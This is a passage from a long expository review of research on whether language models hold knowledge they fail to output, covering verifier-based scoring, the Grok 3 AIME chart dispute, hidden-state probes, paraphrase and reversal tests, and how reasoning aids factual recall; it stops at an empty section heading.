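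Comparing how well a model judges answers with how well it produces them is hard, because a judge that rejects everything scores well when most of the proposed answers are wrong. Davidson and colleagues avoid this by giving correct and incorrect proposals equal weight, so a judge that always gives the same reply scores 50%. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UQ*, found that stronger models improved faster at judging answers to hard exam questions than at answering them. But they compared plain accuracies, so part of any gap between judging and answering may come from the high share of wrong answers. They then used models to screen answers to 500 questions that nobody had solved on the question site Stack Exchange. The best model's answers passed the screening on 15% of the questions, and human reviewers confirmed that some of these answers were correct. Nie and colleagues warn that such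 judges are often wrong, and use them mainly to rule out bad answers before a person reviews the rest.

Models can also reject a correct answer that they produced. In an example from *RankAlign*, the small model Gemma-2-2B gives "fruit" as the most probable word to complete "Olives are a kind of", but answers "No" when asked whether olives are fruit. If it verified its own samples, it might discard the correct answer.

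### The dispute over the Grok 3 chart

The same model's score can vary widely with the selection method, which led to a public dispute in February 2025. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) stated in its text that Grok 3 had scored 93.3% on that year's AIME by majority vote over 64 samples (cons@64). A chart compared the new models' scores with that of o3-mini-high, a version of OpenAI's o3-mini, which had answered each question only once.

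| Model | One sample | Vote of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
| o3-mini-high | 86.6% | not shown |

An OpenAI employee objected that the chart left out o3-mini-high's score with voting. The AI news site Data Phoenix pointed out that both Grok models scored lower than OpenAI's with one sample each. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied to the objection, "We just used the same method you guys used", according to LatestLY. OpenAI had mixed single-sample and voting scores in an earlier chart, but that chart gave the advantage of voting to its older model o1, which scored lower with a vote over 64 samples than o3-mini-high did with one sample. Tech Edition also noted that OpenAI had mostly compared its models with each other rather than with a competitor's.

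The objection to the comparison was justified, but a vote over 64 samples can change how models rank as well as raise their scores. Grok 3 mini was ahead of Grok 3 with one sample and behind it with a vote. The larger model's most common answer must have been correct on more of the problems, even though its average attempt was less reliable. Using the same number of samples would not have made the comparison completely fair, because one model may require far more computation per sample than another. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out that the cost of reaching each score remained unknown, the blog Kowatek reported.

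xAI later gave separate results for different ways of using Grok 4. On Humanity's Last Exam, it reported 25.4% for the model alone, 38.6% with tools such as web search, and 44.4% for a version that combines several AI agents, according to Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*.

### Whose answer a verifier selects

When an outside verifier chooses the answer, the score measures the model and the verifier together. OpenAI's 93% score for o1 was obtained by using a scoring function to choose among 1,000 attempts. It shows that o1 can produce the correct answers, but not that it produces them more often than other answers or could identify them without the scoring function.

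With enough attempts, a model can produce the correct answer by guessing. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses include the right one 63% of the time. A random number generator paired with a perfect verifier would therefore score 63% on the exam. Guessing may similarly explain the results of Pythia-160M, a tiny language model that Brown and colleagues tested on MATH. It was right in 0.27% of single attempts but gave the correct final answer at least once in 10,000 attempts on 57% of the problems, which few people would take to mean that it knows how to solve more than half of them.

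Reading a model's solutions can help rule out guessing. Brown and colleagues examined 105 GSM8K solutions from Llama-3-8B whose final answers matched the answer key, and found valid reasoning in more than 90%. The reasoning was valid in 11 of the 15 solutions they read from problems that the model solved in at most a tenth of its attempts, and three of the other four came from a problem whose answer key was wrong. Even on problems it rarely solved, the model usually worked out its correct answers rather than guessing them.

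Self-verification supports a stronger claim about the model, because no outside system supplies the judgement. On one AIME problem, 124 of Gemini 1.5 Pro's 200 samples gave the answer 1, and only one gave the correct answer, 601. When the model checked the solutions, it scored the one that reached 601 at 98% and none of those that reached 1 above 36%. The researchers chose this case as an illustration, so it does not show how often the model's most frequent answer differs from the one it rates highest.

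The model was also judging a complete argument, not just the number 601. The high rating is evidence that the model can follow such an argument, as a student may follow a textbook proof without having been able to find it. It does not show that the model already had the answer stored when it wrote 1 in the other samples. To test for stored information, researchers can instead use a probe to choose among the answers.

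## Studies that read the model's internal states

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. If a probe regularly picks the correct answer when the majority vote is wrong, the model may hold information that its answer distribution doesn't reveal. But researchers train probes on answers labelled right or wrong, so a probe may learn something from those labels that the model never uses.

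### How to train and test a correctness probe

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. At each layer it represents every token by a hidden state, which is a list of a few thousand numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and turns the total into a probability:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Here h is the hidden state, w is the list of weights and b is the constant. Suppose the hidden state had only two numbers, 1.2 and 0.4, with weights 2 and −1 and a constant of −0.5. The total would be 2.4 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 1.5, and the probability 0.82.

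In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes of this kind on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The procedure has four steps.

1. Answer. The model answers thousands of questions, and a program labels each answer right or wrong by comparing it with a key.
2. Record. The researchers save the hidden state at one layer and one token of each answer.
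3. Fit. An algorithm adjusts the weights until the probe's probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. The language model itself does not change.
4. Test. The probe scores answers to new questions, and the AUROC measures how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones.

The choice of token makes a large difference. If a model writes "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the best place to read the internal state is the end of "Hartford" rather than the end of the sentence. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, the AUROC was 0.85 at the last token of the answer and 0.71 at the last token of the whole response. The best score based on token probabilities reached 0.75, and the model's judgement of its own answer reached 0.74.

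A probe can also do fairly well before the model has written anything. At the last token of the question, the AUROC was already 0.76. At that point the probe can only estimate whether the model tends to get such questions right, and simple features of the question may help. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe that read only the prompt reached an AUROC of 0.88 in predicting whether a model's program would pass its tests. Prompt length alone gave 0.66.

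Orgad and colleagues also tested each probe on tasks it wasn't trained for. The probes usually did no better than token probabilities, except on tasks that need similar skills, such as another set of factual questions. A probe trained on trivia therefore does not measure correctness in general.

### Choosing among 30 samples

A model can carry a signal that its answer is probably wrong without having the right answer. To look for the right answer, Orgad and colleagues drew 30 answers to each question at temperature 1 and kept the one the probe scored highest.

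They also sorted each question by the pattern of its 30 answers. They classed a question as consistently wrong if the same wrong answer made up at least half of the samples. They classed it as having two competing answers if a correct and a wrong answer each appeared at least five times, with counts no more than five apart, and as having many answers if more than ten different ones appeared. Other classes covered refusals and questions that the model mostly got right.

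The table gives accuracy in percent for Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA. The "consistently wrong" and "many answers" rows include only questions where the correct answer appeared at least once.

| Pattern of the 30 answers | Greedy decoding | Majority vote | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly correct | 88 | 99 | 89 |
| Consistently wrong | 11 | 0 | 53 |
| Two competing answers | 32 | 50 | 78 |
| Many answers | 23 | 38 | 56 |
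| All questions | 63 | 67 | 71 |

Orgad and colleagues report gains of 30 to 40 points in some of the classes where the model showed no preference for the correct answer. For example, when asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, the model answered Caerleon 29 times and Blaenavon, the correct answer, once, but the probe picked Blaenavon.

The researchers needed the answer key to sort the questions, so someone who doesn't already know the answers can't get these gains. The vote scores 0% on consistently wrong questions by definition, and a random choice among the samples scored 15%. The probe's 53% is far above that, which is good evidence that the hidden states help identify the correct answer. But the probe also replaced many correct majority answers with wrong ones, and its accuracy on the mostly correct questions was 10 points below the vote's. Its overall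 lead was therefore only 4 points. For the other three models, the probe's accuracy on TriviaQA minus the vote's was +2, 0 and −3 points.

The probe did better on school mathematics, where it beat the vote by 8 to 13 points for three of the four models and tied for the fourth. It also gained 2 to 21 points on WinoBias, a test in which the model must identify whether "she" refers to, say, the developer or the designer. Some of the WinoBias gain may come from the probe's training labels. Models often follow gender stereotypes on this test, and a probe trained on about 1,500 labelled examples could learn to correct for the stereotype even if the model had no knowledge of the right answer.

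Orgad and colleagues also trained probes on the hidden states from a single greedy answer to predict which pattern the 30 samples would show. On TriviaQA, the AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 for questions where the samples gave many different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions the model consistently answered wrong. One run therefore contains much of the information that repeated sampling would give about scattered answers, but much less about repeated errors.

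### A definition of hidden knowledge

Gekhman and colleagues set out to define what it would mean for a model to know more than it writes. They take all the pairs that consist of one correct and one wrong answer to a question, and calculate

K = (pairs in which the correct answer has the higher score) / (all pairs)

A tie counts as a failure. K resembles an AUROC for a single question. Unlike an AUROC calculated across many questions, K cannot be raised by a score that reflects only how hard the question is, because that score would be the same for every candidate answer.

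Their example is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The table gives three scores from Gemma-2-9B for two correct answers and four wrong ones. P(True) is the probability that the model calls an answer correct when asked to judge it.

| Candidate | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
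| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. By the model's probability of writing each answer, "Volvo" ranks above every wrong answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" ranks below all four. The correct answer ranks higher in three of the eight pairs, so K is 3/8, and a majority vote would return "BMW". The probe ranks both correct answers above every wrong one, so its K is 1, even though it gives "Volvo" only an 8% chance of being correct.

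By this definition, a model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if an internal score has a higher average K than every external score, by a statistically significant margin. External scores may use only the model's output probabilities, while internal scores may use its hidden states. No experiment can try every external score. Gekhman and colleagues tried three: the probability of writing the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True), so a better external score could shrink the gap they found.

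### The test on 1,700 questions

Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions about who someone is married to, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician and who wrote a book. These facts are hard to guess, and each has a single answer. The candidate answers to each question were the model's greedy answer and 1,000 samples at temperature 1, plus the dataset's correct answer if the model had not produced it in the same wording.

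The researchers trained the probe on 2,000 other questions, all of which the model answered correctly with greedy decoding. For each question, they used that correct answer and a wrong one sampled at temperature 2. Because every question had both a right and a wrong answer, the probe had to learn the difference between the answers. If the right and wrong answers had come from different questions, it might have learned to recognize questions that are easy for the model instead.

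The probe had a higher average K than the best external score in all 12 combinations of model and question type. The average relative gap was 40%, equivalent to K rising from 0.50 to 0.70. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. P(True) was the best external score throughout, and Llama's gap was small because its P(True) ranked the answers nearly as well as the probe did. Asking Llama to judge the candidate answers therefore recovered much of the information that the probe did.

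The researchers then used the probe to choose one of the 1,000 samples. The table gives the average accuracy of the three models.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One random sample | 13.3% |
| Greedy decoding | 21.2% |
| Majority vote | 22.0% |
| Probe | 23.7% |
| Probe, with the correct answer always among the candidates | 32.0% |
| Perfect verifier | 44.3% |

The probe's accuracy was 2.5 percentage points higher than greedy decoding's, a relative gain of 12%. At least one sample was correct on 44.3% of the questions, which is the accuracy a perfect verifier would reach. The probe selected a correct answer on 53% of those questions, and the vote did so on 50%. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model may have guessed many of the correct answers that the probe missed.

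A large gap in K did not lead to a large gain in accuracy. Gemma had the largest gap but gained only 1 point over greedy decoding, while Llama had the smallest gap and gained 3.3 points. K is computed from every pair of answers, whereas accuracy depends only on which answer ranks first, so a score can be much better at ordering the middle of the list and still put a wrong answer at the top.

### Correct answers that the model never wrote

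On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. When the researchers added the correct answer to the candidates, the probe sometimes ranked it above every wrong one. This happened on 9% of all questions. When they counted only cases where the model's probability of writing the correct answer was also below 1%, the figure was 7.2%.

An answer with a probability of 0.003 would appear at least once in 1,000 samples 95% of the time, so most of the correct answers missing from the samples are probably rarer than that. Adding the correct answers raised the probe's accuracy from 23.7% to 32.0%, which increased its relative improvement over greedy decoding from 12% to about 52%. Methods that choose among the original samples, such as majority voting and best-of-N, could not achieve this extra gain because they cannot return an answer that was never sampled.

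Luck is unlikely to explain many of these cases when a question has many candidate answers, though it matters more when there are only a few. The figures for the marriage questions imply more than 200 different answers per question, so a random score would rank the correct one first less than once in 200 tries.

The probe was probably also not just measuring how likely the model was to write each answer. It could have learned to do so, because the correct answers in its training data were ones the model preferred, and the wrong ones were sampled at a high temperature. But a probe that scored answers by likelihood would have given a very low rank to an answer the model never wrote.

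Another explanation, which is harder to exclude, is that the probe favours well-formed names that the model doesn't normally produce. The researchers inserted only correct answers, and every wrong candidate came from the model's own samples, so a probe with this bias would seem to recognize the correct answers. Inserting wrong names that the model had never written, such as another bus manufacturer, would test this.

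Even if the 9% figure is right, it doesn't explain why the model fails to write these answers. Gekhman and colleagues compare the failure to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. On one view, the model fails to recall the answer, and a better prompt can fix that.

### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

A probe has thousands of adjustable weights, and it may pick up a pattern in the hidden states that plays no part in how the model answers. One control tests for the worst case, in which the probe separates true from false statements without using anything the model has learned. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, replaced the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers and trained probes to separate true from false statements about animals. The AUROC fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the original probes depended on something the model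 had learned.

The other control is to shuffle the labels before training. If the probe still does well on new examples, the test must be flawed. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) uses this control in a study of cause and effect, and compares the probe with the model's yes/no answer to the same question. It also keeps each question and its reversed form in the same split, so the probe is never trained on one and tested on the other.

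These controls show that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes the information in one task as "present but not used". The task had about 50 possible answers. Using only trials that the model had answered wrongly, the researchers trained a probe on the final layer to predict the correct answer. The probe was right 74% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance.

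To find out what a model uses, researchers have to change its hidden states and check whether the answer changes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) did this on 25 reasoning tasks. For the large majority of questions, adding a suitable list of numbers to the hidden states made the model answer correctly without written reasoning. But each question needed its own list, which the researchers built from hidden states the model produced while reasoning about that question. The list may therefore have supplied the result of that reasoning, so the correct answers are weak evidence that the model already had the answer.

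A probe can be more accurate than the model's answer even when the output probabilities also reveal the right answer. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a model with 0.6 billion parameters answered "yes" on every trial and so scored exactly 50%. A probe could recover the right verdicts, but so could the output probabilities, because "yes" was always more probable than "no" and the size of the margin indicated whether "yes" was correct. Four worked examples in the prompt reduced the bias towards "yes" while largely preserving the order of the cases by margin, and accuracy rose to 82%. Such a bias cannot explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, because K depends only on the order of the candidates' scores, which stays the same when P(True) rises equally for every candidate.

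*Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not* (2026) conflicts most directly with their result. It uses a simpler method, averaging the difference between the hidden states of correct and wrong answers over 50 labelled examples. Its negative result therefore leaves open whether a trained probe would find more.

### Probes that read a different model

A probe that predicts from the question alone whether a model will answer correctly may be detecting only that the question is hard. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested this by using one model's hidden states to predict another model's success. For example, Llama reads a question, and a probe on Llama's hidden states predicts whether Qwen will answer it correctly. If this works as well as a probe on Qwen's own hidden states, the prediction doesn't require any information that only Qwen has.

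One study compared three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. On the full sets, probes on other models did about as well as probes on the model itself. The only exception was that, for one of the three models, probes on the model itself did slightly better on factual questions.

This might mean that models have no private information about their own success, or only that they tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. The models were right or wrong together on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems, so a probe that detects whether Llama will succeed will usually be right about Qwen as well. Ashuach and colleagues removed this overlap by testing the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. A model's own hidden states then gave better predictions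 than the other model's in all nine factual comparisons, by about 5%, but gave no advantage in mathematics.

The 5% is a share of the remaining distance to a perfect AUROC. If the other model's probe has an AUROC of 0.50, a 5% advantage means that the model's own probe has an AUROC of 0.525. In a repeat of the test that also included a model with 32 billion parameters, the reported figures imply an AUROC of only about 0.50 to 0.57 for the three smaller models' own probes on TriviaQA, so even these probes could barely predict which questions their models would get right.

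The comparison also puts the other model's probe at a disadvantage. On these questions, the other model is right exactly when the target model is wrong, so any information it has about its own success pushes its probe toward the wrong prediction about the target model. This may explain part of the advantage of the target model's probe. Even that part would be evidence that models have private information about their own success, since without such information the other model's probe would not be misled. Ashuach and colleagues also considered whether these questions are harder, and argued that this should lower both probes' performance equally.

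The difference between facts and mathematics makes sense if the difficulty of a math problem depends mainly on its structure, which any model can detect, while factual recall depends on what a particular model has memorized. In line with this, the advantage on factual questions was absent in the early layers and grew in the later ones. Much of the signal seems to come from familiarity with names. When the researchers reduced each TriviaQA question to its names and nouns, the probe kept 75% of its advantage over chance.

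None of this undermines the ranking results of Gekhman and colleagues, because their probe compared answers to the same question and so could not succeed by detecting which questions were hard.

### Recall and truth

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection that does apply to the ranking of answers. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, they argue that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it has learned, not whether that thing is true. If Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago" in the training data, a model may write that he was born there. The answer is wrong, but it comes from a strong learned association, as many correct answers do.

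The researchers gave Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 prompts about people's parents, spouses and dates of birth. For each wrong answer, they blocked the flow of information from the person's name to the rest of the text and measured how much the output probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they classed the error as driven by a learned association. In Llama, 1,406 of 8,787 errors (16%) met this criterion. The table gives the AUROC for separating each kind of error from correct answers in Llama.

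| Signal | Errors from learned associations | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.62 | 0.84 |

The probes and the agreement rate failed on the same errors. When a model repeats a false association, its hidden states look much as they do when it is right, so a probe can't reliably catch the errors that repeated sampling misses. These errors made up 14% of the answers about the most popular group of people and 1% of those about the least popular.

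Some of the difficulty arises because the researchers selected wrong answers that resembled correct ones on one internal measure. As a check, they altered the hidden states of the name and of the last token, which they had not used to select the errors, and the errors again behaved like correct answers. An AUROC of 0.69 is well above chance, so the overlap is not complete.

Negation can help separate association from truth. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" contain the same association, but only one is true. A probe that measured only association would score both highly. Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes beat chance on none of the topics for Llama-2-7B, four for Llama-3.1-8B and all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Beating chance is weak evidence, but the 70B model's hidden states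 seem to carry something closer to truth than to association.

Probes trained on simple statements also worked to some extent on questions. Bao and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each of a set of TriviaQA questions and applied such a probe to them. The probe accepted 80% of the answers, and accuracy rose from 55% among all answers to 64% among the accepted ones. It accepted 93% of the correct answers, but also about two thirds of the wrong ones.

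The Volvo example shows how hard it is to tell whether a model knows the answer to a single question. The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" above "BMW", although the model strongly associates "B58" with BMW. The ranking could reflect knowledge of the fact, but it could also come from an association between "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", since the word "Volvo" appears in the question.

### The size of the models

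The main results on hidden knowledge come from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Gekhman and colleagues did not test larger models because they had to generate, label and score a thousand answers per question. The gap could shrink in larger models if they are better at producing what they store, or grow if they store more rare facts.

The few tests on larger models do not settle this. Ashuach and colleagues found the same general pattern in Qwen-3-32B as in the smaller models, but they measured how well hidden states predict success, not how well they rank answers. The results on negation suggest that hidden states change with scale, since the probes failed completely on one 7-billion-parameter model but succeeded on every topic with a model ten times its size. Outside researchers cannot run these tests on the leading commercial models because the companies do not give access to hidden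 states.

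## Experiments that ask for the same fact in different ways

Researchers without access to a model's hidden states can look for stored facts by asking for the same fact in several ways. They change the wording of the question, its direction, the text around it, or whether the model reasons first, and they sample each version several times. If one version reliably gets the right answer and another does not, the failure on the second probably doesn't mean the model lacks the fact.

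Drawing more samples from a single prompt can't show whether a model gives the same answer when the question is asked differently. Each prompt has its own distribution of answers, and the most common answer may change from one prompt to another.

### Ten questions about one fact

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) applied this design to 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, in a benchmark called WikiProfile. The paper distinguishes encoding, whether a model has stored a fact, from recall, whether the model produces it when asked an ordinary question. In the title, an empty shelf is a fact the model never stored, and a lost key is a stored fact it can't recall.

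One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again. Each fact has ten tasks:

- Two tasks test encoding. The model reads the start of the Wikipedia article, up to the point where Paterson's name would appear, and either continues the sentence or answers a question about the bassist.
- Four questions test recall without the article. Two ask for the bassist, one in words close to the article's and one in everyday language. The other two reverse the direction and ask which band Paterson formed.
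- Four multiple-choice versions of the recall questions test whether the model can recognize the answer.

The researchers gave these tasks to 13 models from OpenAI and Google, with and without reasoning, and sampled eight answers to each at temperature 1. Another model graded the answers. A model passes a question if more than half of its gradable answers are correct, which usually means at least five of the eight. This is stricter than majority voting, where the most common answer wins even if it appears in half of the samples or fewer.

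A model *encodes* a fact if it passes at least one of the two encoding tasks without reasoning. It *knows* the fact if it passes all four recall questions.

### The five knowledge profiles

These definitions sort facts into five profiles. The table shows how the fact about Paterson could fit each one, using invented counts of correct answers out of eight. The recall columns list the two questions about the bassist before the two about the band.

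| Profile | Encoding tasks | Recall without reasoning | Recall with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | 8, 8 | 8, 7, 8, 6 | not needed |
| Recall with reasoning | 8, 7 | 8, 7, 3, 2 | 8, 8, 7, 6 |
| Recall failure | 8, 7 | 8, 7, 3, 2 | 8, 8, 4, 3 |
| Inference without encoding | 3, 2 | 2, 1, 3, 1 | 7, 6, 8, 6 |
| Encoding failure | 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 2, 1, 1, 0 |

In the "recall failure" row, the model names the bassist almost every time and fails only when the question asks for the band. A recall failure can therefore involve a fact that the model produces when asked a different way.

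The next table gives the percentage of facts with each profile for four of the models.

| Profile | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Recall with reasoning | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Recall failure | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Inference without encoding | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Encoding failure | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 85.2 |

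GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encoded 95–98% of the facts. Without reasoning, they failed to recall about 25–33% of the facts despite having encoded them. In the models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, and less than 20% of those that were not encoded.

The recovery figure counts facts that a model gained by reasoning but not those it lost. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that some facts become unknown when reasoning is on, so the figure is somewhat higher than the net benefit.

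The encoding tasks could also let a model guess the answer, since the article's opening includes the band's city, its year of formation and its other members. The researchers tried to choose answers that a reader could not guess from the text. Gemma 3 1B encoded only 14% of the facts, so a small model can rarely guess the answer from the text alone, but a larger model may guess better.

### How the definitions widen the gap

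The definition of knowledge is deliberately stricter than the definition of encoding. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two tasks, but it counts as known only if the model passes all four tasks used to test knowledge. Suppose a model passes each task with probability 0.9, independently of the others and whether or not it has the article. It would encode 99% of the facts (1 − 0.1²) and know 66% of them (0.9⁴), so the difference in definitions alone would produce a gap of 33 percentage points.

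This example probably exaggerates the effect, because results on different questions about the same fact are not independent. But requiring a model to pass all four questions clearly matters. Of the facts GPT-5 encoded, it passed both questions in the article's direction for 83%, both reverse questions for 74%, and all four for about 65%. If knowing a fact required passing only the first pair, GPT-5 would not know 17% of the facts it encoded, instead of 35%.

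The unequal rules also complicate a comparison of rare and popular facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited fifth. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the model has stored most rare facts but has trouble retrieving them. In the independent example, though, the same pattern would appear even if rare facts were only a little harder in every task. Pass rates of 0.85 for rare facts and 0.95 for popular ones would give encoding rates of 98% and nearly 100%, and knowledge rates of 52% and 81%.

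The researchers found that their conclusions held when they raised the pass mark for each question as high as 99%. This doesn't address the problem, because a model still had to pass only one encoding task but all four recall questions. Comparisons that use the same rule on both sides are more reliable, including those between the two directions and between reasoning on and off.

### Reversing the question

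Twelve of the 13 models recalled fewer facts when the question reversed the order in which the article presented the two parts of a fact. Earlier researchers named this the reversal curse, after finding that models trained on "A is B" often fail to answer questions that start from B. One explanation is that the model stores the link between A and B in only one direction.

The multiple-choice results suggest that the link often exists in both directions. When the models only had to recognize the answer, nine did better on reverse questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both kinds. Calderon and colleagues therefore describe the reversal curse as a failure of recall.

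However, recognition can be easier for other reasons. In the Paterson example, the reverse question asks which band he formed with three former members of Friends Again, and one of the four options is "Friends Again". A model can eliminate that option without knowing anything about Paterson. If many reverse questions have such options, the multiple-choice results are weaker evidence of a stored link.

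### Changing only the wording

Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of wording in 104 comparisons between questions that echo the article and questions in everyday language. The comparisons were based on the total number of questions a model passed, which would stay the same if a new wording turned 100 correct answers into wrong ones and 100 wrong answers into correct ones.

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) looked at individual questions instead. They paraphrased questions from two factual and two mathematical benchmarks, used two automatic checks to discard paraphrases that changed the meaning, and tested 13 models with deterministic decoding. Overall accuracy usually changed by no more than 5 percentage points, but for up to 23% of questions, the result on the original wording differed from the most common result across the paraphrases.

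Some of these differences don't involve a correct answer. On SimpleQA, GPT-3.5 answered 9.1% of the original questions correctly, and "correct" was the most common result across the paraphrases for 6.8%. The original result differed from the most common paraphrase result on 21.8% of the questions. At most 15.9% (9.1 + 6.8) could involve a change to or from a correct answer, so on at least 5.9% the model must have switched between answering wrongly and not answering.

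Deterministic decoding also makes small changes in a model's answer probabilities look large. Suppose a question has a one-token answer and the model divides all the probability between the correct answer and one wrong answer. If a paraphrase lowers the probability of the correct answer from 51% to 49%, greedy decoding changes from always right to always wrong. Sampling many answers to each wording would show that the distribution had hardly changed.

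Faghih and colleagues describe a correct answer to at least one paraphrase as evidence of latent knowledge, and correct answers to all of them as reliable knowledge. The first standard becomes easier to meet by luck as the number of paraphrases grows. A vote across paraphrases falls between the two standards. On the factual questions, they counted votes for results such as "correct" and "incorrect", so different wrong answers counted together against the correct one, unlike in an ordinary self-consistency vote.

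*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports that even unrelated prose in the prompt can change how much a model relies on memorized facts.

### Why reasoning helps with simple facts

Naming the bassist of a band involves no calculation, so it's not obvious why writing out reasoning should help. Reasoning may just make the samples more varied, so that a correct answer turns up more often by luck. If a model goes from no correct answers in eight samples to two, its coverage improves, but most of its answers are still wrong. Spreading probability more evenly over the possible answers cannot raise the correct answer's probability from below half to above half.

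Luck can't be the main explanation for the models trained to reason, because Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning also increased the share of questions those models answered correctly on nearly every sample. The Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, however, reasoned only because they were prompted to. Reasoning made them more likely to give at least one correct answer but less likely to be correct consistently, as the luck explanation predicts.

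*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) studied other possible effects of reasoning by testing three models with reasoning on and off: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. The models answered two sets of 1,000 factual questions, with up to 100 samples per question. Coverage was consistently higher with reasoning on, and in some cases it nearly doubled for Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected subset of SimpleQA. Multi-step questions did not benefit more than simple ones, but there were too few of them for a precise comparison.

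The researchers then tested two mechanisms in Gemini 2.5 Flash. One is that the model uses the extra tokens to do more computation, regardless of their content. To test this, they replaced the model's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated until it was as long as the original. Single-sample accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other set. Writing the phrase only once helped less, so the gain did not come only from switching the model into its reasoning mode. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit grew with the amount of filler up to about 2,000 tokens, then declined.

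For example, without reasoning, the model answered that Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame in 2019. With reasoning, it only restated the question and planned a web search it could not carry out, but then gave the correct year, 2018. It also gave the correct year when meaningless filler of similar length replaced the reasoning.

Filler never matched real reasoning in the coverage tests, so the content must also matter. The second mechanism is factual priming, in which recalling related facts makes the answer easier to retrieve. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from the model's reasoning, removed statements that directly gave the answer, and gave the model the remaining list with reasoning turned off. The list recovered most of the gain in coverage and worked much better than meaningless text of similar length.

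This test doesn't completely separate priming from other uses of the list. The researchers removed statements that linked the answer to the question, but the name itself could remain elsewhere in the list, where the model might pick it out. In their example, the model could name the tenth king of Nepal after receiving the names of the first nine. The list may have primed the tenth name, but it also meant the model didn't have to work out which king was the tenth.

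Recalling false facts while reasoning can also lead a model to a wrong answer. On SimpleQA-Verified, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time when every fact the researchers could check in the reasoning was correct, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Hard questions probably cause both false facts and wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared samples for the same question.

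### Supplying the first token

A stronger hint is to begin the answer for the model. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer and let them continue with greedy decoding. On English questions whose answers had at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. Giving the models a random first token instead lowered accuracy.

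The hint could also help a model guess the answer. If the first token of "Bobby Paterson" is "Bobby", for example, it rules out every bassist with another first name. Sok and colleagues therefore call errors that the hint corrects "cue-recoverable" and look for separate evidence that the model has stored the answer. They found that the models could also answer most of these questions without a hint, through their own sampled reasoning. The models also continued a correct first token more confidently than an incorrect one of the same type and similar initial probability, even when the correct token was not among their top choices.

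### Confident errors on known facts

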